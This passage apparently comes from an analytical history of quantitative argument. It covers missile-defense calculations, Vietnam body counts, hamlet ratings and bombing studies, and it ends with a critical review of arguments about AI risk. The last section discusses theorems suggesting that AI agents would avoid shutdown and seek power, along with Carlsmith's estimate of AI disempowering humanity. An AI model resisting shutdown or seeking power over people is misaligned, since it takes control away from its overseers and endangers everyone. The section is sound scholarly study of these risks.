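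Nobody showed that the Soviets could do this. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, said the United States had considered such a system for Minuteman and rejected it. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, pointed out that the Soviets might have to compute hundreds of trajectories within seconds. In the Soviets' place, he would have wanted enough warheads to send two to every silo. His letter is one of nineteen in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), which a professional journal published after the dispute.

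In June 1969 Rathjens wrote that retargeting was the main difference between the two estimates. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended Wohlstetter's analysis in the same set of letters, replied that many small warheads gave nearly the same result without retargeting. The last row of the table supports them, but that row depends on a classified estimate of how many warheads an SS-9 could carry, which most readers could not check.

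Other opponents of Safeguard made weaker calculations. Ralph Lapp, who advised opponents in the Senate, calculated that 76 percent of the Minutemen would survive what he called maximum Soviet capabilities. He assumed that the Soviets would have only 333 SS-9s, hold a quarter of them in reserve, and aim two warheads at each silo they attacked. By his own figures, one arriving warhead was almost certain to destroy a silo, so the second would usually have done more damage elsewhere. Lapp later raised the number of SS-9s to 500 but made them much less accurate, and still calculated that 500 to 750 Minutemen would survive. Wohlstetter noted that little besides Lapp's conclusion had stayed the same.

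His own result was also sensitive to missile accuracy. He said that if the CEP were 250 feet smaller than he had assumed, 400 SS-9s could destroy as many silos as 500 could.

### The 1971 inquiry

Safeguard survived the critical Senate vote in August 1969 by 51 to 50. That November, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. According to *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which was critical of Safeguard, he stressed Minuteman's vulnerability and said the society need not consider every issue in the debate.

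The society appointed a committee of six. Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, refused to take part in the investigation. Their chief opponent was a member of the society, and they were not. In September 1971 the society devoted an issue of its journal to the committee's report, which contained 11 pages of professional guidelines and a much longer appendix on the missile debate.

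The committee approved of Wohlstetter's work and criticized his opponents in detail. It faulted how Rathjens handled the silo calculation and rejected Wiesner's claim to have used the Pentagon's official figure for the chance of destroying a silo. It also objected that Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. The committee called some of the opponents' alternatives impractical, including launching Minuteman on warning of an attack and moving bombers to commercial airports.

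Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the debate in 1969, thought the committee was biased and preoccupied with trivia. He agreed that Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But he wrote that it was disputed whether Rathjens had misread the chart, and that any such error had not affected the estimate he gave the Senate. This could be true if Rathjens had used other published data, though the calculation does depend on the hardness of the silos.

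The guidelines were mostly ordinary good practice, such as running sensitivity tests and, in a public dispute, making one's analysis available to the other side. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, praised them. Peters, Nelson and colleagues (1972), in *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, thought the guidelines' language was unsuitable for practitioners. Robert Kaiser, a member who supported the inquiry and endorsed the guidelines, was uncomfortable that the committee had applied them to testimony given before they existed.

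Five of the society's thirteen officers and council members opposed publication. They did not think the society should act like a court, especially without agreed rules or the power to make witnesses appear. Philip Morse, who had begun the American work on submarines and was the society's first president, threatened to leave. He objected that the report seemed to treat honest disagreements about assumptions as dishonesty or bad science.

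Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, answered that the main people named had received a draft four months before publication, with an offer to publish their comments, and that Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had declined. He added that the minority had not shown any of the committee's findings to be wrong. His reply had merit, but by then the report was also useful to one side in the dispute. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote to the society's president that he had discussed the work with Nixon and that the society had "performed a magnificent service."

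### Whether the calculation mattered

The biochemist Paul Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, divided the Senate's decision on whether to buy Safeguard into three questions: whether the missiles needed protection, whether Safeguard would protect them, and whether it was worth the money and the political drawbacks. Supporters had concentrated on the need for protection and opponents on whether Safeguard would work. The committee that judged the witnesses examined mainly the need, so it left out much of the opponents' case.

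Garwin argued that Safeguard would help only against a narrow range of Soviet forces. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a few SS-9s without a defense, while a large SS-9 force could use up the interceptors or destroy the two radars that protected Minuteman. Suppose the United States wants 200 missiles to survive and needs a defense to save that many once the Soviets have 1,300 warheads. If the defense can't save 200 missiles against more than 1,430 warheads, it is useful only when the Soviets have between 1,300 and 1,430. Starting from 1,300, the Soviets could defeat it by adding slightly more than 10 percent to their force.

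Doty thought 500 SS-9s was close to the number that made Safeguard look best. The committee's guidelines called for sensitivity tests, and this was an obvious number to vary. The difference between 5 and 25 percent did not surprise him, since "high school mathematics" was enough to derive either figure from its assumptions.

Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the Soviet force grew. They also accused the opponents of a double standard. The opponents stressed the limits of existing Soviet missiles when they discussed attacks on silos, but assumed that the Soviets could use much better technology when they discussed attacks on Safeguard. The complaint was fair, but whether enlarging Safeguard made sense depended on what it would cost each side to respond to the other. Near the end of its report, the committee criticized the administration for avoiding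 the question of how easily the Soviets could counter a defense, but it gave the question less than two pages itself.

Doty also found a double standard in the committee's work. It accepted retargeting because it was possible, even though neither country was known to have it. But it was much stricter with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who doubted that the Soviets could destroy American bombers and missiles in one coordinated attack. In such an attack, submarines would hit the bomber bases and explode other warheads above the silos, to keep the Minutemen from launching until the SS-9s arrived. The committee wanted anyone who doubted this tactic to show that no reasonable version of it would work.

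Rathjens and Wohlstetter also disagreed about how many Minutemen had to survive. Rathjens thought that a quarter of them could do more than enough damage to deter an attack, and the United States also had submarines and bombers. Wohlstetter replied that each type of force had its own weaknesses, so it was risky to let one become vulnerable and rely on the others. He also thought it wasteful to maintain a large missile force if an enemy could destroy most of it. Douglas Brooks, a member of the society, criticized both sides for arguing about small differences in Minuteman's survival without first working out how much protection the whole American force needed.

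An audit of this kind can catch a misread chart or a foolish plan of attack. It can also show which assumptions lead two analysts to different answers, as Wohlstetter had largely done before the inquiry began. These findings do not establish which assumptions are right, and the Senate could not have determined whether Safeguard was worth buying from even a perfect estimate of silo survival.

The threat developed more slowly than the calculations had assumed. At the end of 1971, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Soviet Union still had no confirmed test of a missile with independently aimed warheads. According to Bunn and Tsipis, it began testing a much more accurate guidance system for such missiles in the fall of 1977. Simple calculations then indicated that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles once it had enough of the new weapons. This "window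 of vulnerability" became the main justification for a new generation of American missiles, although Bunn and Tsipis argue that the calculations did not adequately account for the uncertainties of an attack.

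## Body counts and hamlet ratings in Vietnam

While the Senate debated a hypothetical missile attack, the United States was fighting a war in Vietnam and recording it in great detail. Units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, and advisors graded thousands of hamlets every month. Blackett's group had made very good use of wartime records, but those records covered events that were easy to verify, such as whether a merchant ship reached port. Many of the Vietnam figures came from people who could not easily check what they reported and sometimes had reasons to prefer one answer.

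### The crossover point

The United States was fighting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, and the North Vietnamese army that supported them. According to Tufts University's *Vietnam*, a history of wartime violence against civilians, American troop numbers grew from 184,000 in 1965 to 495,000 in 1968. The war had no fixed front lines, so commanders could not judge progress by the ground they had taken. American forces often cleared a village and moved on, leaving the Viet Cong free to reclaim it.

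General William Westmoreland, the American commander, pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The point at which losses exceeded replacements was called the crossover point. The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported, was a proxy for progress toward it. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add troops too, and where it would end.

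This simple calculation produces a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Suppose units report 8,000 enemy dead in a month. Analysts add 35 percent for wounded men who die later or never fight again, and 2,200 for defectors and prisoners. The enemy gains 12,000 men through recruitment and infiltration from the north. The table compares this invented month with two others in which the reports are the same but some of the reported dead should not have been counted.

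| | All 8,000 dead count | A quarter of the reported dead are false | 3,000 of the dead are militia left out of the strength estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead who count | 8,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Wounded who never return | 2,800 | 2,100 | 1,750 |
| Defectors and prisoners | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Total losses | 13,000 | 10,300 | 8,950 |
| Replacements | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Change in enemy force | −1,000 | +1,700 | +3,050 |

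For every three false deaths, the estimate of enemy losses also includes about one wounded man who did not exist. An exaggeration of only 9 percent of the reported dead is enough to make a growing enemy force appear to be shrinking.

The last column reflects a real dispute over whom to count as the enemy. In 1966 and 1967 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the enemy had perhaps twice as many people as the military's estimate of just under 300,000. Most of the difference was part-time village militia and political workers. The military headquarters in Saigon argued that the militia were not a serious fighting force, and the official estimate of November 1967 gave no figure for them. But the militia laid mines and booby traps, and American units included dead militiamen in their body counts. Subtracting those deaths from an estimate that left out the militia overstates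 how fast the enemy force is shrinking.

Even a true crossover might be of little use. A force of 285,000, the figure Westmoreland gave Johnson, would last almost 24 years if it shrank by 1,000 a month, and a force of 500,000 would last almost 42.

Alain Enthoven, the head of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, made a similar calculation from the military's own figures in May 1967, after Westmoreland had asked for about 200,000 more troops. He told McNamara that, on optimistic assumptions, the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, 400 more than the enemy could replace. At that rate, about 21,000 a year, it would take ten years to wipe out the enemy force. This was a good use of doubtful data, because the strategy looked poor even if the body counts were accurate.

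### Who counted the dead

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, list the body count among the Army's preferred measures, along with ammunition fired, days of large operations, and the ratio of enemy to American deaths. Combat units counted the people they killed themselves. An officer usually commanded a battalion for only about six months, and the body count was one of the few results he could show.

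A unit could raise its count by inventing bodies or counting the same ones twice. It could also count dead civilians as Viet Cong, which was easy because many guerrillas were part-time fighters who lived at home and wore no uniform. Soldiers could shoot at anyone in areas that commanders had designated free-fire zones. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. In a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 percent said the whole chain of command had carefully followed those rules before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969.

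An invented body makes the war look better than it is. Killing a civilian and reporting an enemy death also raises the count, but it can make the war go worse if the victim's relatives join the Viet Cong or stop helping the government.

Captured weapons gave a rough check on the body count. The Army's 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969, but only 748 captured weapons, or about one for every fifteen bodies. The ratio was a reason to ask who the dead were, but it doesn't prove that most were civilians, because the Viet Cong carried off weapons when they could and some of their people were unarmed.

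American deaths and enemy attacks on bases were much easier to record accurately than enemy deaths. Dell and Querubin trust the wartime figures for the first two but treat the body count with suspicion. But the body count was the figure that mattered for a strategy of attrition. According to the Tufts history, officials in Washington accepted the reported enemy dead without much question until January 1968, when the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked across the country in the Tet Offensive.

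### Fights the enemy chose

The Systems Analysis Office objected to attrition for a more basic reason than errors in the count. It sorted accounts of 56 fights in 1966 by how the fights began.

| How the fight began | Share of fights |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacks an American defensive position | 30% |
| Enemy ambushes or surrounds a moving American unit | 23% |
| Enemy fires on American troops as they land by helicopter | 13% |
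| American unit is surprised by an enemy in prepared positions | 13% |
| American unit attacks prepared positions it knew about | 5% |
| American unit ambushes a moving enemy unit | 9% |
| Both sides are surprised | 7% |

In the first four rows, which make up 79 percent of the fights, the enemy either chose to attack or was waiting. American commanders had a clear advantage of this kind in only 14 percent. If the enemy decided when to fight, it could also roughly control its losses by fighting less when they became too high and waiting until it had replaced the men.

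This changes what more American troops can achieve. Suppose the enemy loses 10,000 men a month, 7,900 of them in fights it chose. If the United States doubles its troops and so doubles enemy losses in the other fights, total losses rise only to 12,100. An analyst who assumed losses were proportional to American troops would have predicted 20,000. The Army briefing on missile defense that Kent criticized in 1962 made a similar mistake by leaving out how the enemy would respond.

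Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and long written accounts probably cover dramatic battles more often than routine ones. The side that starts a fight also has only partial control over how it ends. The Viet Cong chose to launch the Tet Offensive and suffered terrible losses. But Tet also supports the office's main point, because the enemy's losses rose sharply when the enemy decided to attack.

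### The office's defense of itself

Many people later blamed the obsession with numbers in Vietnam on McNamara and the civilian analysts he had brought to the Pentagon, some of whom had worked on nuclear forces. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith replied in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the Systems Analysis Office had never had a prominent role in the war. It had no authority over strategy or operations, which the commanders and the Joint Chiefs of Staff controlled. Enthoven and Smith thought the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis.

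They were defending their own record, but the evidence mostly supports their account of who was in charge. The office's best-known findings were evidence against attrition, but Westmoreland kept pursuing it. The Army favored the body count because its officers believed in winning by firepower. The office had somewhat more influence over troop numbers. Johnson approved only about a quarter of the 200,000 troops Westmoreland wanted in 1967, and Enthoven's calculation was one of several arguments for refusing the rest.

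In *No Sure Victory* (2011), Gregory Daddis, a historian and former Army officer, argues that the Army collected figures on almost everything without working out which of them would show whether its strategy was succeeding. This supports Enthoven and Smith's claim that their office did not run the war. It gives less support to their suggestion that more analysis would have helped, because the Army already had more statistics than it could interpret. Daddis writes that the main failing came from relying on summary figures without asking what they implied about policy, "not from a lack of effort" by the people who collected the data.

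The defense also applies better to the office than to McNamara, because he wanted numbers from the field and one of the war's largest reporting systems began at his request.

### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, was an attempt to measure pacification, the government's effort to make the countryside safe and win its people's support. Every month, each American district advisor graded every hamlet in the district. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where the results went into a computer.

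The form covered 35 topics. Advisors graded indicators from A to E in six groups, which ranged from Viet Cong attacks and political activity to schools, medical care and public works. They also reported problems such as Viet Cong taxation, refugees, and misconduct by friendly troops. An A was worth 5 points and an E was worth 1, and the average of the indicators determined the hamlet's overall grade. An overall A meant the hamlet was completely pacified. Hamlets the Viet Cong controlled had a separate category.

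Averaging can hide what an official most needs to know. If half the indicators concern security and get a D, and the other half concern development and get an A, the average is 3.5, halfway between B and C. Guerrillas may visit this hamlet every night, but its new school and clinic make it look reasonably secure. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found two main factors behind the answers, security and development, which together accounted for about 95 percent of the variation the items had in common, so a single grade mixed two different things.

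### Checking the grades in 1967

The Army soon paid for an independent test. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed advisors in 40 districts, and Vietnamese students from Saigon University questioned 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned these interviews into their own ratings and compared those ratings with the advisors' grades.

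Advisors relied most on what they had seen themselves. Of the 40 advisors, 36 named personal knowledge as a source, and 30 named the Vietnamese district chief. But in districts with poor security, 7 of 11 advisors visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with 6 of 28 elsewhere. Advisors therefore knew least about hamlets in the insecure districts, where the grades mattered most. More than half of the advisors could not speak Vietnamese.

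The table shows the correlations between the advisors' grades and the other ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together, and a correlation of 0 would mean there was no such relation.

| Advisors' grades compared with | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' own ratings | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
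| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | – | – |

Pool and colleagues were generous in calling the security ratings highly reliable and the system as a whole "basically sound." A correlation of 0.53 means one set of ratings accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. Nearly half of the advisors also used village and hamlet chiefs as sources, so the chiefs' answers were not a fully independent check.

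The comparison with villagers was worse. The advisors' grades were within one letter of the villagers' in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent. Some of the disagreement may have come from the villagers, since they knew about fewer than half of the topics and some may have been afraid to speak openly to strangers from Saigon. Still, a commander could not safely have used the overall grade to tell hamlets apart.

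Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisors raised their grades during their tours to show progress. The advisors were more optimistic than the other sources, but mainly about development. A steady bias of this kind does not distort the trend, because if every grade is half a letter too high in both January and June, the change between them is still correct.

Even honest advisors could create false trends. Advisors changed the most grades at the beginning and in the middle of their tours. A new advisor might see a hamlet differently from the last one, and the computer would record this as a change in the hamlet. Pool and colleagues suggested marking such corrections with an asterisk.

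They also said that they had tested reliability, meaning agreement between observers, and could not test whether the grades measured pacification correctly. Their interviewers never entered hamlets rated E or controlled by the Viet Cong, because it was too dangerous. They began their fieldwork in August 1967, so their study doesn't show how well the system worked during Tet.

### The revised scores

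The government then hired a consulting firm to make the system more objective. The revised version ran as a pilot in 1969 and came into use in 1970. Advisors no longer chose the grades. They and their staff answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions, and a computer turned the answers into a score. The advisors did not know how much each answer counted, so they would have had trouble aiming for a particular grade.

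The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating the five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. It then used Bayes's rule to update the probability of each class, based on how likely a hamlet in that class would be to get each answer. The table gives invented probabilities for two answers.

| Class | Points | Chance of reporting no armed Viet Cong | Chance of reporting a guerrilla squad in the village |
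|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 40% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 60% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 80% |

Suppose an advisor reports that nobody saw armed Viet Cong in the hamlet. The probability of class A rises from 20 to 35 percent, and the average points, weighted by probability, are 3.81. The computer would round this to 4, or B. If the advisor also reports a guerrilla squad in the surrounding village, the average falls to 3.0, or C. But class C then has a probability of only 28 percent, compared with 25 percent for D and 23 percent for B. The printed score would not have shown this uncertainty.

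The actual probabilities came from a survey of field officers, who received a letter saying they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor." Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The system looked far more scientific than the old letter grades. In some ways it was better, because it is easier to be consistent in reporting whether the Viet Cong collected taxes than in grading a hamlet. But the system still relied on officers' judgments, which had moved from the form into the computer, where few people could see them.

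Next, the computer combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. If a hamlet scored 4.70 and 4.49, the scores were first rounded to 5 and 4, and the hamlet got a B. If the second score had been 4.50, the hamlet would have got an A. Military planners therefore saw different letters for hamlets that were almost the same.

### What researchers learned about violence

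Long after the war, political scientists used the hamlet data to study why armed groups kill civilians in some places and not others. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) tested a theory of selective violence, in which an armed group targets individuals for what they have done. The theory predicts little selective violence where the two sides are most evenly matched, although one might expect the worst killing there.

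The group needs informers to tell it whom to kill. In a hamlet it mostly controls, people can inform with little fear of revenge, and there are still enemies to inform on. In a hamlet it controls completely, it has much less need to kill. Where control is evenly divided, informing is too dangerous. Indiscriminate violence, such as bombing a whole village, needs no informers, so the theory predicts it where the attacker has little or no control.

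To test this, Kalyvas and Kocher compared hamlets along a scale of five zones, from full government control to full Viet Cong control. They used an estimate, cited in the Tufts history, that the Viet Cong assassinated 36,725 people. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reports that this selective violence was much more common in hamlets that the Viet Cong mostly controlled than in any other zone. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets under full Viet Cong control. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, reported that a prize jury considered both of the study's hypotheses confirmed.

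The hamlet data are better suited to this question than to judging whether the United States was winning. If an advisor rated every hamlet half a grade too high, the count of secure hamlets would be wrong, but comparisons between more and less secure hamlets would still be valid. A more serious risk is that advisors knew more about killings in some zones than in others.

Later work also found limits to the theory. Kalyvas describes a study by Rex Douglass, who used an extended version of the same data and found that the government's selective violence fell mostly on contested and partly Viet Cong areas, where the theory had implied that the government would struggle to find informers. Douglass suggested that the threat of indiscriminate attack might have pushed people into giving information.

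### What bombing did to the hamlets

The effects of bombing are harder to determine because American planners targeted places where the Viet Cong were already strong. If bombed hamlets later had more guerrillas than other hamlets, the bombing may have increased their numbers, or the planners may have correctly picked hamlets that already had more of them.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, followed more than 10,000 hamlets over six months and had the location of almost every load of bombs dropped on South Vietnam. Under several statistical methods, the more often a hamlet was bombed, the more control the Viet Cong had over it afterward. Their explanation was that bombs kill people whether or not those people help the insurgents, so staying out of the insurgency gives little protection.

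Lyall had found the reverse in Chechnya, where insurgents attacked less from villages that Russian artillery had shelled. Kocher and colleagues argued that the number of attacks is a poor measure of insurgent strength, because insurgents don't need to attack a village they fully control. This was a good reason to measure control directly, though the two insurgencies were also organized very differently.

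One of their methods used Viet Cong strength in July and August 1969 to predict which hamlets planes would bomb in September. Dell and Querubin objected that earlier Viet Cong strength could affect later strength even without bombing. The rounding of the revised scores gave them a better comparison.

Air Force planners used the hamlet score as one factor in assigning bombing missions. They saw only the final grade, so two nearly identical hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold could have different chances of being bombed. The data survived because lawyers had subpoenaed the computer tapes in a lawsuit involving IBM. Nobody had kept the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the advisors' answers and the officers' probabilities. They found the probabilities in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

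Their main comparison covered about 12,200 hamlets. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share for all the hamlets was 28 percent. The two groups had been similar before scoring. In the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the scores but planners did not receive them, falling below a threshold made no significant difference to bombing.

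Dell and Querubin's estimates imply that a hamlet just below the threshold was about 3.6 percentage points less likely to be in the more secure of two classes in the next quarter. To estimate the effect of bombing, they essentially divided this gap by the 5.4-point difference in bombing, which gives 0.67. Going from no strikes to strikes in 28 percent of months, the average, would then reduce the chance of being in the more secure class by 0.67 × 28, or about 19 percentage points.

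They also estimated the effects up to the American withdrawal. The table compares a hamlet that received average bombing with one that received none.

| Outcome | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organization is active | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
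| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | −16 |
| People take part in noncommunist civic groups | −13 |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The confidence interval for the effect on guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points, and the estimate for attacks is too uncertain to rule out no effect at the usual standard. The method also extrapolates from a small difference in bombing to one about five times as large, assuming that the effects grow in proportion. The results apply to hamlets where the grade tipped the decision, not to important targets that planners had good intelligence about and would have bombed anyway.

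Most of the outcome data came from the same advisors' reports that were used to calculate the scores. An advisor might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify a strike, or played it down to show that bombing worked. Dell and Querubin checked the results against military records and surveys of villagers' opinions, which showed similar patterns.

When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet's next score fell, which made another strike more likely. A planner looking at the scores would have seen that the bombing was directed at insecure hamlets, as intended, but could not have told from the scores that earlier bombing had helped make them insecure.

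Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a military region commanded by the Army and one commanded by the Marines. The Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines put small units in villages, worked with local forces, and built schools and clinics. The Marines judged their progress partly by counting these efforts. Hamlets just inside the Marine region had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their people had better opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. The two regions had been similar in earlier attacks, geography and the test scores of the troops sent there, but other differences between the Army and the Marines may explain part of the result.

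## Theorems, probability chains and deterrence games about AI

Analysts of the Vietnam War had more records than they could interpret, whereas there are no records of advanced AI taking power from humanity or leading rival countries into war. Some people who study these risks measure how existing systems behave. But three prominent arguments rest mainly on assumptions or subjective estimates: a set of theorems about which goals make power useful, a chain of six probabilities, and a theory of deterrence that borrows from nuclear deterrence.

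### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many researchers suspect that a capable AI system would seek power whatever its final goal, because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021).

In a toy example, an agent can either shut down, which is a single outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. The analyst does not know what the agent values, so he draws a reward for each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a three in four chance that the best one is among the three that require running, and that the agent should therefore keep running. If running led to 99 outcomes, the chance would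 be 99 in 100.

Turner and colleagues did not need the random draw. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. The theorems extend this kind of count to much more complicated environments. Roughly, if one option leads to every kind of future that another does, and to others as well, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first option as favor the second.

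A related result applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Being caught leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. So for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent trying to maximize its long-run average reward should avoid the ghosts, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the game's score.

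They define power as the average, over possible rewards, of the best result an agent could get from where it is. In the toy case, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 after shutting down and 0.75 after staying on. More power does not always make an option better. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best only a third of the time. This can happen when it takes longer to reach the position with more power. Suppose a long road reaches three destinations and a short road reaches two of them. An agent in a hurry should take the long road only if the best destination is the one the short road doesn't reach.

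The proofs concern agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but did not prove that they would. They also wrote that they did not yet understand when an agent seeking power would take it from others.

The largest gap is between counting goals and estimating how likely they are. If training makes shutdown the best outcome nine times in ten, the agent should shut down nine times in ten, even though three quarters of the rearrangements favor staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad behavior.

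RAND's models of duels between bombers and fighters had a similar gap, because nobody seems to have measured the accuracy curves they required. For AI, the missing input is how often training produces each kind of goal. This is easier to study than a future bomber's accuracy, because researchers can train many systems and watch what they do. But it is also easier to overlook, because someone can count every rearrangement equally without naming it, while the duel mathematicians had to name the accuracy curves they lacked.

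### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the law. A catastrophe requires agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. An agent that prefers not to be switched off may not want power nearly that much.

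He also shows that the count depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the rest of the world still has three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times in four. The same reasoning that implied an agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

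A defender of the theorems could answer, probably rightly, that a sensible agent would see all nine states as much the same. But that answer relies on knowing something about the agent's values, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary. Thorstad in effect ran a sensitivity test by changing how the outcomes were described, and the conclusion reversed.

His other main example is an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he assigns to these acts would make him a criminal, but this does not mean he came close to being one.

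Turner came to a similar view of his own work. In a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he called himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and gave his two papers on power-seeking as examples. The memo quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. There are enormously many ways to answer the sums it has not seen, and nearly all of them are wrong. That count implies that the network should fail on new sums, but trained networks get them right. Training favors some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions is a poor guide to what training will produce.

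Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose arguments about deceptive AI the memo attacked, agreed that counting possible behaviors is invalid. He said that in his own arguments he counted settings of a network's internal parameters, and that many more settings produce some behaviors than others. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

Other replies defend part of the original claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) built a more abstract model and found "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, though the idea may have limited value for prediction. Turner rates his second paper, which drops the assumption of optimal behavior, more highly than his first. He writes on his website, TurnTrout, that the second paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training.

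Rejecting the count does not show that AI systems are safe. Turner's memo excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter described training an AI for a very long time based on its results, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea". Thorstad is more reassured by language models' grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal over many steps.

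### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021), Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He split the argument that one would happen into six premises and judged the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The table also shows the effect of changing each of the first five judgments by ten percentage points.

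| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 55% | 65% | 75% |
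| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Few people could justify an estimate of 40 percent rather than 30 or 50 for a question like the third premise. But if five such estimates all move ten points up or all move ten points down, the highest overall probability is more than six times the lowest. With changes of twenty points, the overall probability ranges from about 0.5 to 25 percent.

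In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Progress in AI bears most directly on the first two premises, and treating both as certain would raise the 2021 figure to just under 10 percent. Together, the third, fourth and fifth premises do the most to keep that figure low. According to Thorstad, leading arguments for the third and fourth both rely on instrumental convergence, so someone who changes their mind about that idea should revise both probabilities.

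Carlsmith's chain of premises has the same structure as Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a nuclear force that has to retaliate. But the Air Force could fly a bomber to measure its range, or run an exercise to see how quickly orders arrived. It also had many bombers, so a probability of 80 percent meant that about four in five would get past a given hurdle. Carlsmith's premises describe a single course of history, so their probabilities can't be read as proportions in this way.

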